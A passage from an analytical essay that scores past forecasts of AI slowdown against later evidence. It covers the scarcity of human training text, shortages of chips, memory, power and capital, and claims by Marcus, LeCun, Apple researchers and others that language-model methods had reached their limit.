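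Later training sets provide a test of these forecasts. The figures below for DeepSeek and Microsoft come from the companies' own reports, and the rest come from the *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
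| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 33 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 33.6 trillion |

Musk's claim was wrong. Within months, developers published training sets more than twice the size of Llama 3.1's. In 2026, Microsoft assembled more than 30 trillion tokens, none of them generated by language models, although it used some sources more than once.

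Sutskever's remark is harder to score because he gave no number, but it has held up better. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the supply of human text grows slowly, by 0 to 10% a year, and published training sets have stopped growing since spring 2025. If they had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens, they would have reached 58 trillion after two years. Some newer models use far fewer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion, both from August. But the plateau may have other causes. Developers have been moving compute to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their training sets.

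The contents of training sets are better evidence of scarcity. Llama 3.1 used no generated text in pretraining. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 17 trillion tokens, of which models wrote about 8 trillion, according to the *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter, by size, of the data released in November with *K2-Horizon* (2026), and most of the rest is reasoning, worked problems and rewritten material. Microsoft avoided generated text and used books, academic papers, news and public code as well as the web, and it paid to license some of its data. Some website owners have begun to block the crawlers that collect training text.

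A rough calculation also suggests that most of the easily obtained text is already in use. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, held about 130 trillion tokens by the 2024 estimate. If 10 to 40% of that is good enough, it contains 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, about the size of the training sets in the table. The wider indexed web holds roughly four times as much text as Common Crawl, but developers have to crawl it themselves or pay for access. Human text has not run out, but it has become scarce, in the sense that developers now pay for it, reuse it and work around the shortage.

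The 2024 forecast is therefore still open. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) says leading developers are now entering the period when data limits scaling, because the web can supply only about a tenth of the text needed for the next hundredfold increase in compute. The forecast date still looks reasonable judging by compute. The right amount of text for a training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, is 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run of this size would arrive in mid-2028. Published training sets suggest a later date. Even if they resumed growing 2.4-fold a year from 33 trillion tokens, they would not reach 400 trillion until 2029.

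Progress in AI capabilities, meanwhile, did not slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* announced in December 2025 that it had sped up. As Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* points out, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 recorded faster progress on almost every conventional measure and also warned that human text might run out between 2026 and 2032. Progress might have been faster still with unlimited text. But anyone who relied on the 2022 forecast to plan for a slowdown by 2026 would have been wrong. The forecasters themselves expected in 2024 that developers would find ways round the shortage, and that expectation has held up so far.

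### Where data still binds

The strongest substitutes all work best where a program can check the answer. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues from this that models became good at programming because software is extremely well documented, with 28 million public repositories that preserve discussions and failed attempts along with the finished code. It adds that mathematics had less text, but computers can check much of it, so developers could generate the rest.

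Published papers in laboratory science record the results but leave out most of the failed experiments, design choices and arguments with colleagues. A model can generate any number of plausible experiments, but somebody has to spend months in a laboratory to learn which ones work. The essay concludes that data remains the bottleneck wherever it is sparse, private or impossible to verify.

The essay goes too far in claiming that models show no notable signs of generalizing beyond the tasks they trained on. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that benchmark scores correlate well across different domains, which would be surprising if every ability depended on its own supply of data. But most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the correlation is weak evidence about work where answers are hard to check. METR's test is more relevant to that kind of work, and it supports the essay, since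 METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Anyone who still expects a data shortage to slow AI should name a field where answers are hard to check and a way to measure progress in it, such as the share of AI-designed experiments that working scientists think worth running.

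## Scoring the forecasts that chips, memory and power would run short

Developers get around the shortage of text mainly by generating data and using reinforcement learning, both of which take extra computing power. The supply of chips and electricity therefore matters more than it did when developers could just train their models on more of the web, and forecasters have predicted shortages of both.

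In August 2024 Epoch AI published a detailed estimate of how long training compute could keep growing at about fourfold a year, the rate at the time. It concluded that this growth could probably continue until 2030, when a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be feasible, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It expected developers to run into limits on electric power first and on chip manufacturing second.

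### The 2024 forecast and its power sum

Epoch AI considered four possible limits and calculated the largest training run that each would allow by 2030. It counted chips in *H100-equivalents*, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

| Limit | What one developer could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
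| Power at several linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays between training steps | (not a supply) | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

The delays matter because many steps in training have to wait for the step before, however many chips the developer has.

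The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs up to 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power such a run would need. Chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030, arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double that, and runs would last three times as long.

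$$\frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \times 27\ \text{MW} \approx 5{,}600\ \text{MW}$$

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts (GW). It estimated that the capacity of US data centers of all kinds, then about 40 GW, might reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 GW, enough for the run with little to spare.

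The factor of three for longer runs is the least reliable part of the estimate. Spreading the same training over more months reduces the power it needs but not the total energy. Without that factor, the run would need about 17 GW, twice the expected supply. Epoch AI later calculated that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and warned that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer.

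The forecast also covers only feasibility. Epoch AI set aside whether anyone would pay for such a run, so the forecast could still be right even if nobody has attempted one by 2030. A scorer can instead check the quantities along the way.

### How far runs and sites had come by late 2026

Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a public estimate. If compute had grown exactly fourfold a year from Llama 3.1, the largest run in July 2025 would have used a third of Grok 4's compute, so Grok 4 was ahead of that pace.

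Only outside estimates exist for later models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates how much power leading companies could give to a single training run each year, which chips they would have, and how much compute those chips could deliver in three months at 40% of their top speed. For comparison, the last column below shows fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1.

| Year of model | Power for the run | Nesov's estimate (10<sup>27</sup> FLOP) | Fourfold growth (10<sup>27</sup> FLOP) |
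|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 | 2.6 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 20 | 10 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 80 | 41 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 100 | 164 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 220 | 655 |

On these estimates, the largest runs stay ahead of Epoch AI's trend until 2029 and then fall behind it, reaching 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2031, about a year later than the trend. Most of the gap arises because Epoch AI allowed about seven months for a run and Nesov allowed three. If the hardware that Nesov expects for the 2030 model ran for seven months, it would deliver about 2.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI forecast.

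The largest data centers have also grown quickly, though somewhat more slowly than training runs. In August 2024 the largest site had the computing power of 80,000 H100s. In May 2026 the largest, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of 760,000. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It projected that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. Running at 40% of top speed, a site of that size could repeat Grok 4's training run in one to two weeks.

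A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP over seven months would need about 13 million H100-equivalents. If the record for computing power at a single site kept doubling every seven months, one site could handle the run by late 2028. The record for electrical capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW when it held the record for computing power in early 2026. If capacity doubled every ten months from there, a site would reach 6 GW during 2028.

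OpenAI's own figures provide a check on the power calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at 0.2 GW and 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and at 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100-equivalents two years later. Power per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1, an efficiency gain of about a third each year, compared with the 28% Epoch AI had assumed.

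The 2024 estimate of supply now looks too cautious. It implied that the largest company would have about 10 GW for AI in 2030. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. That forecast may prove wrong, but OpenAI could reach that capacity two years late and still beat the estimate.

### The shortage of GPUs and packaging

An AI chip, or GPU, has logic circuits that do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data, and a dense layer of wiring that joins the two. Fitting these parts together is called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that logic, memory and packaging have all been in tight supply since 2023.

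In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, AI companies could not get enough of Nvidia's H100 chips because demand grew even faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of that year and 420,000 in the fourth. The total computing power of new AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, faster than in any year since.

Packaging was the tightest input, and TSMC responded by building more capacity. According to trade estimates that Epoch AI collected, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon still took nearly all of this output. By the end of 2025 they took 80 to 85%, and packaging was no longer the main problem.

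In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI named packaging and memory as the two inputs then limiting chip production, and expected manufacturers' planned expansions to provide enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030. It was right about packaging. The chip total also looks within reach. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2 billion by the end of 2030, and the largest run in Epoch AI's middle estimate would need only 100 million.

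### The shortage of power and finished buildings

By 2025 some buyers were receiving chips faster than they could house them. In a podcast interview that autumn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was now short of finished buildings close to power rather than chips, and that it might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in.

Epoch AI had good reasons to expect power to be the first limit. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, had said that it was possible to find a site for a 1 GW data center but hard to find one for 5 GW. Northern Virginia, the largest US hub, had nearly 300 data centers sharing about 5 GW, and its main utility planned for growth of only 10 to 15% a year. The most recent power stations above 3 GW had taken about five years to build.

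Developers avoided some of these delays by generating their own electricity. xAI ran its first Colossus site partly on mobile generators because the local grid had too little capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Developers could also spread a training run over several linked sites, as Google probably did for Gemini Ultra. Construction also went faster than the record of large power stations suggested. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders could finish a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less.

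Developers could afford expensive power because chips cost much more. Epoch AI expected the equipment to power a large cluster in 2030 to cost about 40% as much as its chips. Doubling the price of that equipment would raise the combined cost by only about 29%, so a company that already has the chips will usually pay the higher price rather than leave them idle.

OpenAI, which rents much of its computing power from Microsoft, tripled its data center capacity in 2024 and tripled it again in 2025, the year of Nadella's complaint. Shortages of power and buildings did delay some chips, so Epoch AI's forecast that power would be a constraint was partly right. So far it has been wrong about the order, because packaging became a constraint before power did, and memory became the main one soon afterward.

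### The shortage of memory

As the packaging shortage eased in 2025, high-bandwidth memory became scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the same four chip designers used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. Newer chips need a lot of this memory, with 288 gigabytes in each Nvidia B300. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Memory rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

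US export controls gave American buyers some relief by blocking sales of this memory to China. Samsung alone had shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the controls took effect. But the three suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines inside them.

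This shortage came closest to slowing the supply of computing power. Newly sold computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the sixfold growth of 2023, though part of that fall is a return to normal after an exceptional year. In October 2026 Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

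Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still about what optimists predicted. *AI in 2030*, the report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI in 2025, forecast that installed computing power would keep growing 2.3-fold a year. Installed computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI reported in November that the chips Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026, when memory was sold out, had twice the total computing power of those it shipped the quarter before.

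### Who went without

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from Moonshot. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the input. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. Output falls because long inputs take more arithmetic to process, and because the chips have to reread a stored record of the input for each new token, which uses up memory bandwidth.

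Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. If demand was at the top of that range at the end of 2025, it would overtake capacity for short requests after about a year and a half, and for medium ones after less than five months. It would already have been eight times the capacity for the longest requests. Long requests are typical of AI agents, which work through many files and steps, so a shortage would affect agents well before it affected people asking a chatbot short questions.

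Developers did begin to ration access. Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at peak hours and rewarded them for using its models at other times. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Developers have also dropped models that were expensive to run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for programmers that July, saying that GPT-4.1 did similar work at a much lower cost.

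These are limits on access, but the best models kept improving. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026, while memory was at its scarcest. The leading developers could avoid the worst of the shortage by outbidding everyone else. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year.

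Serving customers competes with research for chips. Most of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training in 2024, but serving users took about half in 2025. Research still gained because the total more than quadrupled. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be more than twice as many as all the chips it had a year earlier.

Developers held back from larger training runs in 2025 for other reasons besides a lack of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a big run. Grok 4 had the largest run of all, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

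However, memory may have limited the most advanced models in 2024. A model has to fit into the fast memory of the machines that run it, and splitting it over more machines makes it slower. Nesov estimates that the training compute available in 2024 was best suited to a model of about 4.2 trillion parameters, while the servers of the time could run at most about 1.3 trillion at a comfortable speed. On this account, developers trained smaller models than they otherwise would have. Nvidia's next machines, which linked 72 chips and had over ten times the memory, removed the limit. GPT-4.5 probably came out too early to benefit from them.

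The shortages slowed and rationed access to AI much more clearly than they slowed progress in the best models. Those models would presumably have been somewhat better with unlimited chips, though nobody can observe how much better. But a safety plan that counted on any of these shortages to hold back the best models would have failed.

### Money

Each of these shortages eased, or hurt the leading developers less, because someone could pay to expand supply or outbid other buyers. A shortage of money would be harder to overcome. *AI in 2030* named a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons AI might fall below its trend, alongside tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

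Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. Fortune (2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

These companies used to pay for their data centers out of profits, and some no longer can. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that data center construction had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by October. Companies in that position have to borrow,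 sell shares or draw on savings, which makes them more dependent on investors' confidence.

That confidence weakened in the autumn. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance the spending, what it would earn, and whether politicians would slow data center construction.

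It is too early to say whether the fall in share prices will reduce the supply of computing power. For a while, buildings under construction will still be finished and chips on order will still be delivered. An Epoch AI study in August concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but that was before share prices fell. The best evidence that spending will continue is revenue. Anthropic's sales rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, far faster than the threefold yearly growth that *AI in 2030* assumed.

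The 2030 forecast also requires far more spending on a single cluster. *AI in 2030* projected that the hardware for that year's largest training runs would cost about $200 billion. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW. At the same price per gigawatt, a 6 GW site would cost about $190 billion, roughly Amazon's entire capital budget for 2026.

### The case that supply will bind before 2030

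The leading developers have so far increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if they started at 20% and their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. If the world total instead grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the newer figures for chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028. Google and Meta want chips too, so Anthropic and OpenAI would run out of room to grow sooner.

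A single training run has more room to grow, since the largest runs in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. *AI in 2030* projected that runs would grow 4.5-fold a year and capacity 2.3-fold. At those rates, a run would need a quarter of the world's AI chips after about three and a half years, which is a larger share than any developer had in 2025.

After that, the frontier could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

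The physical supply chain has less slack than it had in 2023. Manufacturers expect memory to stay in short supply through 2027, and advanced logic chips may run short next. In 2024 and 2025 the four big chip designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. If AI's use of those wafers doubled every year and total output stayed the same, AI would take nearly all of them by 2028. Output will grow, but new chip factories take years to build.

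Construction plans show early signs of slower growth. Epoch AI's list of known sites has none larger than Colossus 2 until October 2027, and the site due then, with 2 million H100-equivalents, would have about half of what the seven-month trend implies for that month. Meta's Hyperion would be closer to the trend in January 2028, with 3.7 million against about 5 million, which would put it three or four months behind. Epoch AI's database covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute, so it may be missing larger sites, but some of the listed ones will probably open late.

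Nesov estimates that the largest training runs will grow about fourfold a year from 2026 to 2029, then only about 1.7-fold a year until 2031, because companies will by then be adding data centers more slowly. This is what a limit that actually slows growth might look like. The earlier growth depends on companies reaching 10 GW each by the end of 2027, which is ambitious.

The case that growth in computing power will slow around 2029 is therefore fairly strong. It is stronger than the case for any of the earlier shortages, because the leading developers will have used up much of their ability to outbid others. But the case is only for slower growth. Epoch AI points out that even if capital spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips each year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers would keep training new models with them. Whether AI progress also slowed would depend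 on how much developers could gain from better algorithms on the computing power they already had.

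## Scoring the claims that the algorithms had reached their limit

Some critics argued that buying more data, chips and power would not help much because the methods themselves were close to their limit. Most of these critics claimed only that one method was running out, but many readers took them to mean that AI was about to stall. The first claim can be true and the second false if researchers find another method.

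### Marcus and the wall

The best-known version of this claim is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 Nautilus essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The title is more definite than the text, in which Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "may already be running into scaling limits". He wrote that larger models had begun to disappoint on toxic language, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, but gave no date or threshold. Many of his examples came from GPT-3. In one, he and a colleague asked it to continue a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died.

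Marcus drew part of his evidence that scaling had begun to falter from DeepMind's paper on Gopher. Later that month, DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed that part of this apparent limit came from a poor balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Marcus's claim about reasoning was clearly wrong. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Marcus's claim about truthfulness is harder to score because he did not specify a test.

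A defender could reply, with some justification, that the gains in reasoning came from new training methods while Marcus was criticizing plain scaling, but this reduces the essay to a claim about one method. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. The essay supports that reading, since Marcus complains in it that the measures that improved with scale did not capture genuine comprehension. But nobody can score the claim about AGI until someone defines the term.

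Marcus's proposed remedy has held up better. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary software. He pointed to a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by three to one. Models now write and run programs, which makes them hybrids of a kind, although the neural network determines what code to write.

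### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had an argument that looked more like a proof. Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

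$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens less than 0.005% of the time. LeCun called autoregressive models "doomed" and wrote that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

The algebra is fine, according to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), but the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" that same month, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. PPC Land reported that by September 2025 his slides stated this assumption beside the formula.

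Even if both assumptions held, the formula would not imply that progress must stop. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to give the longest task that a model completes at a success rate *s*:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes a 69-step task half the time, and cutting the error rate to 0.1% extends that to 693 steps. The same improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.9%, so short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can handle grows tenfold.

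Sinha and colleagues then tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named the words one after another, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, almost always got the first step right, but its chance of completing a run without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterward. Making the models larger did not remove this effect. The errors were therefore not independent, and these models did worse than a constant error rate would predict.

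Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not affect the recent reasoning models they tested. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in one response. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

The assumption that models cannot recover from errors is also wrong. A model that writes out its working can notice a mistake and correct it before answering. Reasoning models write many more tokens and do better on hard problems, although under LeCun's formula every extra token should lower the chance of a correct answer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by older and newer models and found that the newer ones adapted much better after a mistake, while the older ones tended to repeat the action that had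 failed.

How errors build up on realistic tasks is less clear. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The agent's 50% time horizon would then be its half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long. METR had found 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% ones. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

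*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that success curves cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly the easy ones. Success rates can therefore fall with length more slowly than Ord's first model predicts, even if the failure rate is constant within every task. In Zhao's experiments, two open reasoning models made more errors on the same opening steps when the whole task was twice as long. Models seem more likely to get a step wrong when it is part of a longer task, partly because they have more to keep track of.

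These details affect how reliable agents are, but they have not stopped the trend. The longest 50% horizon grew from just over two hours in August 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. Under the formula, this means the failure rate per hour of work fell by a factor of about 17.

In the podcast interview, LeCun also predicted that over the next few years many systems would plan their answers before giving them, and that their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, six months later, so he was right about planning. But o1 and its successors still write one token at a time, so he was wrong about the design. LeCun had objected that a language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. Reasoning models use more computation on harder questions by writing more tokens.

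LeCun's 2024 slides also listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use as things language models were not good for. Most of that list is out of date, but he has not changed his mind about large language models as a method. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that they are not the future of AI.

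### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) describes the reports, which included disappointment with Orion, a large OpenAI model. The reports were probably accurate. Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew from its service for programmers. The Epoch Capabilities Index had also risen slowly until the middle of 2024.

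Developers had been disappointed by the gains from larger *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Like his remark about "peak data", this was a claim that one method was reaching its limit.

OpenAI had already released o1 in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length. The model did better with more of this training and with more time to think, which gave developers two new ways to improve models by using more computing power. On a set of PhD-level science questions designed so that a web search won't answer them, the best model of June 2023 had scored barely better than guessing. According to TIME, o1 was the first AI system to score higher than human experts on these questions. OpenAI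 announced o3, which was better still, in December, at about the time several newspapers were running headlines about a slowdown.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told TIME that high-quality data was especially scarce for reasoning and mathematics. That was a fair description of human text, but reinforcement learning made up for the shortage, and mathematics became one of the areas where AI improved fastest.

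Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor published the most careful assessment at the time, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, in December 2024. (Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.) The 2024 assessment made three claims that have all held up well: that it was too early to declare the scaling of models dead, that industry insiders were bad forecasters with an interest in the answer, and that more inference compute would probably bring rapid but uneven gains, mostly on problems with clear correct answers.

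Narayanan and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models made poor agents. On a test of reproducing the results of research papers, an agent running o1-mini scored 24%, compared with 38% for one running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They blamed prompts written for other kinds of model and a lack of training with feedback from real software. They thought both problems looked fairly easy to solve, and that solving them might make agents much more capable. Developers later started training models in simulated computer environments, and agents have improved greatly since.

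Two of their other expectations were less accurate. Narayanan and colleagues thought that progress would depend more on new algorithms than on investment in hardware, but reinforcement learning and long reasoning turned out to need a lot of hardware. They also compared the excitement about reinforcement learning to an earlier wave in the 2010s, when the technique mastered games but did not spread much further. It has now spread to software engineering and mathematics, although it is still unclear how well it works where nobody can check the answer. In their own experiments, when a model kept generating solutions until a slightly unreliable automatic checker accepted one, performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then got worse, which suggests that reliable checking matters.

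They declined to predict whether progress would slow, on the grounds that the answer depends on how one measures capability.

Tests that stop models from writing out any reasoning suggest that the underlying models have improved quickly too, so the gains do not come only from longer thinking. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's 50% horizon under this restriction at between 15 and 40 minutes, though the tests were almost too easy to measure it. The same forecasters had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. This is evidence against the view that the field was lucky and that progress would have stalled if reasoning models hadn't come along.

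### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, argued that reasoning models had a limit of their own. It tested them on puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The models handled five disks well, struggled at seven or eight, and failed completely with slightly larger stacks.

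Two further results seemed more damaging. As the models neared collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same point even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

LeCun's formula offers a simpler explanation of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success if the error rate per move stays constant. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time, which implies an error on about one move in 150. At that rate, it would solve nine disks 3% of the time and ten disks 0.1% of the time. The team analyzed 25 attempts at each size, so R1 would usually solve nine disks once or not at all, and its accuracy did collapse at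 nine disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on a variant of the puzzle fit an accumulation of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning.

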